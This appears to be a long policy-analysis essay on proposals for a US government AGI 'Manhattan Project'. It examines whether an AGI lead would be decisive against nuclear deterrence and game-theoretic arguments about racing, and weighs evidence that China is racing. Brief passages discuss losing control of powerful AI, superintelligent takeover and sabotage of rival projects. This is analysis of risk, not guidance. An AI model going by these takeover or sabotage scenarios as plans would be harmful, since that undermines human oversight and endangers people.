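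The Special Competitive Studies Project also wanted options for attack. It called for several "moonshot" programs to acquire AGI "for national security purposes", including a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region to give agencies ready access. The National Security Council would draw up ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had turned into weapons against the United States. The memo gives biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and automated propaganda as examples, citing NSCAI's final report. The project argued that the United States had organized for cyber warfare too late and shouldn't repeat the mistake.

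Its defense memo proposes much less. The Pentagon would bring the leading AI companies together, help them overcome obstacles and protect their staff, buildings and intellectual property. In return, the companies would help the government adopt AI and find weaknesses in adversaries' systems. The memo raises the fear that by 2030 the American military could be only the fourth most powerful entity in the country, behind three AI developers. Aschenbrenner had the same fear about chief executives. Both justify government involvement partly by the balance of power inside the United States, a reason unrelated to China.

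The most direct calls for weapons didn't ask for AGI. According to The Washington Post, the draft order would have launched a series of Manhattan Projects to develop "military technology", but the newspaper's account doesn't list any weapons or mention AGI. In a passage of their book quoted by The Nation (2025), Karp and Zamiska wanted the United States and its allies to keep "exclusive control" of the best battlefield AI, including targeting systems and swarms of drones and robots. They argued that American military supremacy had helped to prevent war between great powers for most of a century, and that software would now deter war as nuclear weapons had. They thought the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon had requested for AI in 2024, or 0.2% of its proposed budget, was far too little.

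This sort of AI is much narrower than AGI. A drone swarm needs to recognize targets and coordinate its movements, but it doesn't need to match people at law or biology. Karp's proposal comes closest to the original Manhattan Project because its rationale, mission and deliverable are all military, but it would not create a national AGI project.

### Command, money and restraint

None of the proposals called for simply nationalizing the AI companies. Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with them might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture among AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the Senate would confirm the senior officials. He pointed out that private companies would have a far larger role than they have ever had with nuclear weapons, which they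 may help build but may never possess once assembled.

The Special Competitive Studies Project preferred a military chain of command for its Washington cluster. A general would lead it under the president's AI adviser, an arrangement based on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to produce COVID-19 vaccines. Warp Speed had a medical purpose, but the cluster was meant to serve national security, and its building would be on a military base.

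Harris and Harris thought the Department of Energy would most likely oversee the project because of its experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nonproliferation. DARPA, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the CIA would support it. Most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run frontier research day to day, so companies would keep doing the technical work. Cost was another reason to involve the private sector. Harris and Harris put the big cloud companies' expected investment for 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending, and thought the project would cost well over that each year. They therefore suggested letting private investors earn returns from any model that the project could sell safely. Investors would have little reason to fund the project without sales, so the plan creates an incentive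 to develop civilian products that the Manhattan Project never had.

The safety measures in the Special Competitive Studies Project's AGI memo are almost entirely about keeping AI away from thieves, not keeping it under control. The memo recommends export controls, cybersecurity standards, measures against espionage and, more vaguely, international norms to reduce global risks. It has no plan for an AI system that disobeys its operators. The companion memo criticizes the Pentagon for concentrating too much on risks.

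Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously. He imagined officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous warning signs, while intelligence reports showed China catching up. He wanted a lead large enough that the project could give up some of it for safety, but he set no rule for when the project should stop.

Harris and Harris wanted the power to halt development if evidence showed a serious security breach, a failure of oversight or a system too hard to control. They also proposed reserving computing power and staff for research on control, protecting whistleblowers, and giving overseers direct contact with technical staff. Until the control problem was solved, the project would build the narrowest tools that could preserve the American lead. The commission's recommendation includes none of these measures. Hastings-Woodhouse,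 who cites that recommendation as an example of the calls for such a project, devoted her own paper to safety features.

| Proposal | Advantage sought, and over whom | Who would run it | Military uses named | Civilian uses named | Safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | AGI "leadership", by implication over China | Executive branch, through contracts; no agency named | None | None | None |
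| Situational Awareness | A lead that could decide a war, over China and other authoritarian states | National security officials with AI and cloud companies | Countermeasures first, then new forces and enforcement of nonproliferation | Private products, after the danger passes | Control research, secure sites, possible delays |
| Draft order, per The Washington Post | "America First in AI", over foreign adversaries | Not reported | Unspecified military technology | None reported | Industry-led agencies to evaluate models |
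| Special Competitive Studies Project | Dominance "for the next century", over China | A general under the AI adviser, for the main cluster | Attacks on hostile AGI systems | Economic growth, AI in civilian agencies | Mostly protection against theft and misuse |
| Karp and Zamiska | Supremacy in battlefield AI, over adversaries generally | Government and technology companies | Drone swarms, robots, targeting | None | None in the book excerpt; Karp's 2023 essay asks for limits on AI's access to critical systems |
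| Harris and Harris | Decisive and perhaps permanent advantage, mainly over China | Energy Department oversight, companies doing the research | Denial capabilities, sabotage of rival AI projects | An "offramp" into the market | Power to halt, control research, whistleblower protection |

### Safety and democracy as reasons

A government can want an AI project for reasons other than military superiority. In a May 2023 Politico article, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He worried that companies were racing to build systems they didn't understand, and he wanted them to disclose their plans confidentially and agree on safety rules. The government would build high-security data centers with no internet connection, where the companies would have to train and test risky models. The project would mainly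 produce knowledge of how to keep AI under control.

Even Hammond's plan had a second purpose, since government agencies could have trained models for their own needs on the same machines. He didn't propose weapons, but a later administration could have requested them without building anything new.

Unlike Hammond's proposal for a government project, Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, argued for military superiority. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by expanding quickly, securing its supply of chips and keeping them from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the technology's benefits to other countries in return for their support. Most of the essay is about medicine, mental health and poverty, and Amodei didn't propose a single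 government project or ask the government to take over development.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both wanted democracies to act together, and both modeled their offer to share benefits on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. They differed mainly on how soon the public would see the benefits. Amodei treated cures and growth as the point of the effort, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to come only after the world was stable.

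The reasons are hardest to separate in Harris and Harris. They argued that the United States needs a lead whether one worries most about weapons, about losing control of AI or about too much power in too few hands. For someone worried about control, the lead gives researchers more time. But they conceded that rushing ahead without the tools for control might make matters worse, so part of the lead would have to come from slowing China down through sabotage and other offensive operations. A concern for safety can therefore create a demand for offensive tools almost as directly as a wish for superiority does, and knowing that a project's founders cared about safety wouldn't be enough to predict what it would make.

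### Objections and influence

A reply to the commission in Lawfare argued that AGI leadership was vital but that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. It recommended an effort more like Apollo, involving the whole of society. The concern is sensible if the aim is prosperity as well as security, though copying Apollo wouldn't provide a goal as definite as a Moon landing.

Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks raised a more basic objection in March 2025. Wang ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, at the time, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. According to Outlook Business, their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals will accept a lasting imbalance, when they would more likely act to prevent it. The attempt to gain a superweapon could then provoke the conflict it was supposed to win. Only two months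 earlier, Schmidt's own Special Competitive Studies Project had called for "Manhattan-styled" programs in its AGI memo.

Harris and Harris agreed that China would respond, and thanked Hendrycks for some of their points about sabotage. But they argued that any American company close to superintelligence would provoke the same reaction, with or without a government project. This is a fair reply to the concern about provocation, but a weaker defense of their own plan, which adds deliberate attacks on Chinese AI programs to whatever alarm the research itself would cause.

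The Nation criticized Karp on moral grounds, accusing him of celebrating the Manhattan Project as a technical achievement and a source of national pride while ignoring the bomb's capacity to end the world. But Karp had opened his 2023 essay with Oppenheimer's regrets about the bomb, and had called for guardrails on AI's ability to connect itself to power grids, air traffic control and defense networks. He thought that adversaries would build AI weapons anyway, so American restraint would only leave the country exposed.

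Others repeated the commission's phrase more readily than its details. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the recommendation as a "centralized, state-led effort", but the commissioners' request for contracts with companies and others does not clearly support that description. The paper adds that Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed the call in July 2025 and linked it to an expansion of nuclear power.

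The main AI order that Trump signed in January 2025 did not launch the Manhattan Projects in his allies' draft. It listed human flourishing and economic competitiveness alongside national security as reasons for American dominance in AI. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* (2025), published that November, likewise committed the institute to American leadership in AI "for human flourishing".

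## What decisive advantage means and whether an AGI lead would give it

The case for a national AGI project often rests on the prediction that the first country to build AGI could then defeat any rival. If that is right, racing might make sense even at great cost. If the first country would only have better drones and hackers for a year or two, the United States might still want to lead, but it would have much less reason to put its money and computing power into one emergency program.

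### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the holder might also have to be safe from every present and future attack. How large an advantage is needed also depends on the opposition, so technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

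In debates about national AGI projects, "decisive advantage" usually means a lead large enough for one state to prevail over all others, including those with nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect that the first builder of superintelligence could neutralize its opponents' defenses with few losses and little risk. The limit on losses is important, because a state that could beat its rivals only by losing several of its own cities would not have a decisive advantage.

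A technical lead is much less than a decisive advantage. It means having better models in the laboratory, perhaps before anyone has made a weapon with them. Battlefield superiority means being able to win battles, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh partly by adopting drones early. Deterrence means being able to do an attacker enough harm that an attack isn't worth trying, and even a weak state can have it.

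In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how a weak country can deter a much stronger one. North Korea has 7% of the American population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger and more skillful side tended to win. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. To be decisive, an advantage would have to let its holder disregard the other side's willingness to risk nuclear war.

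An actor with such an advantage also might not use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people have reasons to hold back, such as a reluctance to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that many of these reasons wouldn't apply to an artificial system. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it didn't use them to take over the world. It may not have been able to, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army to Germany.

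### Aschenbrenner's argument

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most detailed case by an advocate of a government project that superintelligence would be decisive. The argument has three premises.

1. Automated research would compress decades of progress into a few years. Hundreds of millions of AGIs would take over AI research and make a decade's progress in algorithms in about a year, which would lead to superintelligence. Billions of superintelligent scientists and engineers would then speed up weapons research in the same way.
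2. A gap of 20 to 30 years in military technology can decide a war, as the Gulf War of 1991 showed.
3. A large enough gap defeats even nuclear deterrents. Better sensors would find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

He concluded that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq. He thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improved fast enough.

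His figures better support a decisive advantage from the longer leads than from the shorter ones. He imagined a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten times the normal speed. At ten times, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of normal progress, which matches his Gulf War gap. A four-month lead equals only about three years. For four months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance at sixty times its normal speed.

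Aschenbrenner had a separate reason for thinking that a lead of months might be enough. In a very fast takeoff, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far better than any person, and the stronger system might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons at scale. He also mentioned swarms of small drones and new biological weapons, but his argument that such a short lead might be enough depends heavily on cyberattacks.

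Amadori and colleagues describe a related belief, that once AI does AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. The gap in ability could grow even if the gap in time does not. If a rival makes the same advances four months later, it stays four months behind however fast progress becomes. To extend its lead from months to years, the leader would have to slow its rival down or have far more computing power.

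### The gap between American and Chinese models

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were about as good as those of second-tier American laboratories. His example was Yi-Large, which roughly matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. He expected that within a few years their algorithms would give American companies the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, if they could keep those algorithms secret.

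The gap has since looked smaller. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many reasoning tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

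These comparisons cover published models and leave out any that companies have kept private. Good scores on general tests also don't show that a model is useful to an army. Still, a typical lead of seven months is shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner compared with the Gulf War, and a national project would have to lengthen that lead considerably to meet his main standard.

Theft could shorten the lead instead. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. If that plan is realistic for the United States, it is presumably realistic for China too, and neither government can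 count on a long lead.

### What the Gulf War shows

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991 and had months to prepare its positions, but the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's count, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributed this to technology that was better but not unimaginably so, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and sights that let tank crews see through darkness and dust.

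That technology had been in service for years. The Army had received its first M1 tanks in 1980, and the F-117 stealth aircraft had been operational since 1983. Crews had trained on them, and factories had built them in quantity. The coalition then spent more than five months moving forces to the region and more than five weeks bombing before the ground attack. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence about a gap between two armies' equipment in the field, but it offers little evidence about a gap between two countries' laboratories.

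It is also unclear how much of the result came from technology. In a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle noted that Marines in much older tanks also suffered very few losses. He argued that Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and that the coalition's equipment let its skilled crews exploit those mistakes to inflict heavy losses. On this account, a better-trained enemy with Iraq's equipment would have done much more damage. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war isn't evidence of what a technological gap would achieve against a nuclear-armed country.

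Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the American government, also told a Senate subcommittee that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a new technology well matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. NSCAI's commissioners had made a similar point in 2021. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre did list the sudden arrival of a "wonder weapon" as a danger, such as a system so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that its owner could disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. But he presented this only as a possibility, alongside a slower shift in the balance of power, weapons in the hands of amateurs, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race itself.

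CNAS reaches a conclusion close to Mitre's. Its report assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and still finds that having it would "not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The owner would have to find military and economic tasks that AGI does well and more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS thinks this may sometimes be unworkable. RAND researchers likewise treat developing AGI and gaining military power from AI as separate races, which different countries could win.

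### From a better model to weapons in the field

The military advantage from a lead in AI depends heavily on how long it takes to turn a model into something troops can use. Suppose the leading country reaches a new AI capability L months before its rival. It then needs T months to field the capability, which includes designing and building equipment, testing it and training people. The rival needs R months to do the same after it catches up. The leader fields the capability after T months and the rival after L + R months, so the leader's advantage in the field lasts L + R − T months. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

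| Case | Model lead (L) | Rival's fielding time (R) | Leader's fielding time (T) | Lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fielding | 4 months | 18 months | 24 months | −2 months |
| Longer model lead | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| AI speeds up the leader's fielding | 4 months | 18 months | 3 months | 19 months |
| AI speeds up both sides' fielding | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months |

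In the slow-fielding case, the country that builds the model first fields its weapons two months after its rival. Tripling its model lead to a year would gain it eight months, while cutting T from 24 months to 3 would gain it 21 months with no change in the model lead. Two people can therefore agree about the race to AGI but disagree about its military result if one expects T to stay near two years and the other expects it to fall to a few months.

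Fearon expects T to stay long. Even if AGI had brilliant ideas for a drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, organize production and make thousands of small decisions about how the armed forces would use it. Many of these people would have conflicting interests or private information. He thinks the biggest military effects may come from making the defense industry far more efficient, but those gains depend more on a country's politics and institutions than on AGI.

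Aschenbrenner expected AI to remove much of this delay. In his view, once AI solved robotics, automated factories could multiply and produce billions of drones within years. He admitted that unknown frictions could slow this process, but thought the advantage would be too large for them to change the outcome.

A fall in T gives a lasting advantage only if R stays high. A rival that reaches the same AI capability four months later might use it to speed up its own factories, which would shrink the lead in the field back to four months. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore holds only if the leader acts in that short time or stops the rival from catching up at all.

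T also varies widely between weapons. A cyberattack is software, so an agency might use a new one within weeks of having the model. A network of sensors that tracks submarines across an ocean would take years to manufacture and install at anything like today's pace. The fastest weapons to field are probably not the ones that could disarm a nuclear power.

A national project that sought military superiority from AGI would have to do more than train the best model, because most of the advantage in the example comes from fielding it quickly. The project would have reason to begin work on weapons and their production before the model was ready.

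### Whether a technology gap could defeat nuclear weapons

A decisive advantage requires being able to either destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it can use them or stop nearly every weapon it launches. Fearon doubts that AGI could do either, and he intends the argument to apply to superintelligence too.

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. The operation would take thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse all of it in real conditions. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining the sensor data needed for such an attack may be beyond any computer. The defender could make the problem harder by adding decoys or choosing routes at random. Submarines could also hide in large lakes, such as Lake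 Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.

Fearon thinks governments can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks to protect them from hacking, which looks like a quicker form of attack. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Missile defense would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner cited Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let three through. A country facing much better defenses could also stop relying on missiles. Fearon suggests it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, and notes that Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly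 because of American missile defense.

Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he reasonably adds that nuclear weapons might not be the worst problem in that case. Some of his countermeasures, such as new decoys and launchers, take time to build, and rivals might not have that time if the country leading in AI could field new weapons in three months. But they already have submarines and mobile launchers, while the attacker would have to build most of what it needed. The attacker would also have to be ready for every nuclear power, since disarming China would still leave Russia's arsenal.

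Fearon's argument is stronger on this point than Aschenbrenner's, mainly because a leader would need great confidence to attempt such an attack, and AGI could not easily provide it. He accepts that AGI could help win conventional wars. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and either country could gain a large advantage for a while if it alone had the skill to hack military networks. The evidence therefore supports the hope that an AGI lead could bring at least temporary battlefield superiority, but nobody has yet made a convincing case that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

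### The Manhattan Trap

Other critics accept that the advantage would be decisive and argue that this is a reason not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions they find in the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrents.

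If all this is true, China's government would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to. The project might stay secret, but its power use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem either, because keeping out spies who could erase the American lead would give China more reason to attack.

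Even if a project avoided war, it could lose control of the system it built. A system able to defeat every army would then be a mortal danger to its builders, and the very fast progress that makes a decisive advantage possible would leave them little time to develop controls. If the builders kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over other Americans as the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy could survive such a concentration of power.

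They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The table shows one state's payoffs in their example, with higher numbers being better. The other state faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, so a state with these payoffs would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that their conclusion survives even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Mutual restraint does remain a stable outcome in that case, but it requires much more trust. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would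 need to be at least 50% confident.

The payoffs could also be wrong, since a government that was sure it could control superintelligence and avoid a war might value winning alone more than mutual restraint. Each side would then do better to race, whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND found in a game-theory study that the race to AGI could take this form, but that cooperation was possible if both countries judged the risks of moving fast to be greater than the benefit of being first.

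Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government might end up racing. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which would be just as bad as losing control. The United States would then build it. An agreement could change this decision if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

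The biggest uncertainty in their argument is probably whether inspections could do that. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the military and civilian uses of AI are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to look into states' military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's description seems closer to the present situation, since the likely builders of AGI already sell their models to the public. Miles Brundage, another contributor, is more hopeful about the largest systems, because they need advanced chips that inspectors could count and track.

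Aschenbrenner wanted an agreement too, but only after the United States had clearly won. It would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted limits on superintelligence. This plan requires China not to attack while the American lead grows, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the lead would threaten China's survival.

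The trap applies more directly to Aschenbrenner's argument than to some others. Katzke and Futerman say that a government can pursue a general lead in AI, for economic reasons or for an ordinary military advantage, without racing to superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race but didn't claim that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrents. Its proposal therefore avoids part of the contradiction but has a weaker case for urgency.

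### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack on an AGI project could also keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A country that alone possessed superintelligence, the paper argues, might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", so other great powers would sabotage any project that seemed close to it. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that they might begin with cyberattacks on data centers and go as far as physical strikes on computing and power facilities. If every government expected this, none would gain by trying to dominate alone. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the threat with efforts to keep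 dangerous AI from spreading and to remain competitive.

Sabotage could erase a project's lead without destroying the project. In the fielding example, the six months of repairs that Harris and Harris mentioned would turn a four-month model lead into a two-month deficit. But the damaged project would keep its knowledge and most of its staff, so its rivals might have to attack repeatedly.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but governments could easily disagree about whether a large training run was a bid for dominance or ordinary commercial development. Sarah Kreps thinks such uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main danger. She argues that a faster, more open race might be safer because each side would know more about the other, but Brundage expects speed to make accidents and conflict more likely. A saboteur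 might also be able to hide its involvement, which would make threats of retaliation a weaker deterrent.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses that governments act on what they think AGI will do, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if Fearon is right about the technology and such a strike is impossible. Some evidence for this comes from exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. This supports the prediction that frightened governments would act, but it gives little reason to expect that they would choose their targets carefully.

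*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Brundage would keep force only as a last resort against a country whose violation of agreed safety and security standards created a clear and imminent danger. This would define more clearly when governments could use force, though they would first have to agree on the standards.

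In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to survive a period in which a rival may be ahead. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons, but it would not try to win the race or slow it down. The strategy makes most sense if leads are short and nuclear deterrents hold, because a country that fell behind would then have time to recover. It might not have that time if Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead could be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

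## The claim that China is racing to AGI

Advocates of an American AGI project often point to China as the reason to hurry. Some say that China is already racing to AGI, while others make the weaker claim that it could start at any time. It's also possible that China would start racing only if the United States did.

These claims justify different policies. If China is already racing, American restraint wouldn't prevent a race, and the United States would have to compete, negotiate or live with a possible Chinese lead. If China could race but hasn't started, the United States has good reason to watch Chinese laboratories, protect its own and keep the ability to move fast, all of which take far fewer resources than racing. If China would start only in response to an American project, the project would create the danger used to justify it. Evidence that China has the means to race doesn't show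 that it is racing, though people often cite it as if it did.

### Helberg's statement

Jacob Helberg made the strongest claim in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, of which he was a member, recommended its Manhattan Project-like program. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take it extremely seriously. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence in the commission's report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend an American race. Helberg didn't reply to his request for comment. Lovely also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These errors are a reason to doubt the commission's technical knowledge, but they aren't evidence about what China is doing.

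One objection to Lovely's critique is that public documents are weak evidence of private intentions. A government that wanted AGI for military reasons might well hide it, and many officials have changed their views of AI since ChatGPT appeared. Lovely accepted that he hadn't shown China wasn't racing, but he thought the commission's failure to find evidence was fairly convincing. He has a point, because the commissioners had a staff and good reason to publish any proof they had. Even if they kept some of it secret, they made a very large recommendation without publishing any evidence for this part of it.

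The claim is older than the commission's report. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch.

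### The Chinese government's plans

Many American accounts of China's ambitions start from a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely put that at about $190 billion, not far above a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese AI market in 2030. A government expecting AGI by then would presumably have aimed for a larger industry. But the State Council wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now.

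The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is more recent and much more detailed, and its main targets are for adoption. According to the news site Minval's retelling of a Foreign Policy article, the plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is unclear what would count. In January 2026 the government added a goal of 1,000 AI agents for industry by 2027. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI Plus plan. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had called for a race to AGI, now also emphasizes adoption. Its *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models, which anyone can download, let Chinese companies put cheap AI into factories, logistics and robots.

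The best official evidence of China's interest in AGI is its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026. One clause encourages the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. However, the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages.

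The translation is also uncertain. One commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that the Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may be closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which doesn't have to match people at everything. Another replied that a five-year plan carries more weight than earlier documents because the government usually ties officials' promotions to the plan's priorities. If both are right, officials have a new incentive to support some kind of general AI, but not necessarily the kind that American advocates of a race have in mind.

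Readers of the full plan differed on how ambitious it was. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced fields. Both can be right if the government badly wants to lead in AI but sees leadership mainly as having better industries. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* similarly judges that the plan's brief, careful reference to AGI suggests a continuing focus on nearer-term uses.

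Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted AI to improve many sectors of the economy (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He did compare China's attempt to make nearly every part of its own semiconductor supply chain to the Manhattan Project. A country that made enough advanced chips could use them to train a frontier model as easily as to run factories, so the chip program is good evidence that China could race later, even if its purpose is industrial.

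### What Chinese companies want

The evidence for a race is stronger for China's companies than for its government. Chief executives at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies have much less money for it than their American competitors. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese companies also disagree about how to build AGI. American laboratories mostly expect to reach it by training larger models with more computing power, but several prominent Chinese scientists think a true AGI would need a body to learn about the physical world.

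Unless he was relying on secret evidence, Helberg seems to have confused a company's ambition with a state program. A Chinese official who reasoned the same way could conclude from OpenAI's founding goal and Altman's statements that the United States had been racing to AGI for years. But Washington had no AGI program in 2024, and some of President Trump's advisers later dismissed the idea that AGI was near.

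The distinction between a company's ambitions and the state's may matter less in China, where the Communist Party has far more power over companies. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) makes this argument, describing a party that erases the boundaries between the state, the military and private business, and treats AI as an instrument of political control and competition with other powers. On this view, the party can use DeepSeek's ambitions for its own purposes whenever it wants.

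The party's power to direct companies is a serious reason to think China could start a state AGI project quickly, but it doesn't show that the party has directed them to build AGI. Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralize computing power, which a state project using today's methods would almost certainly need. Chinese companies give away many of their strongest models. A government that expected the first AGI to bring a decisive military advantage would have good reason to stop this, though the companies could be keeping better models private.

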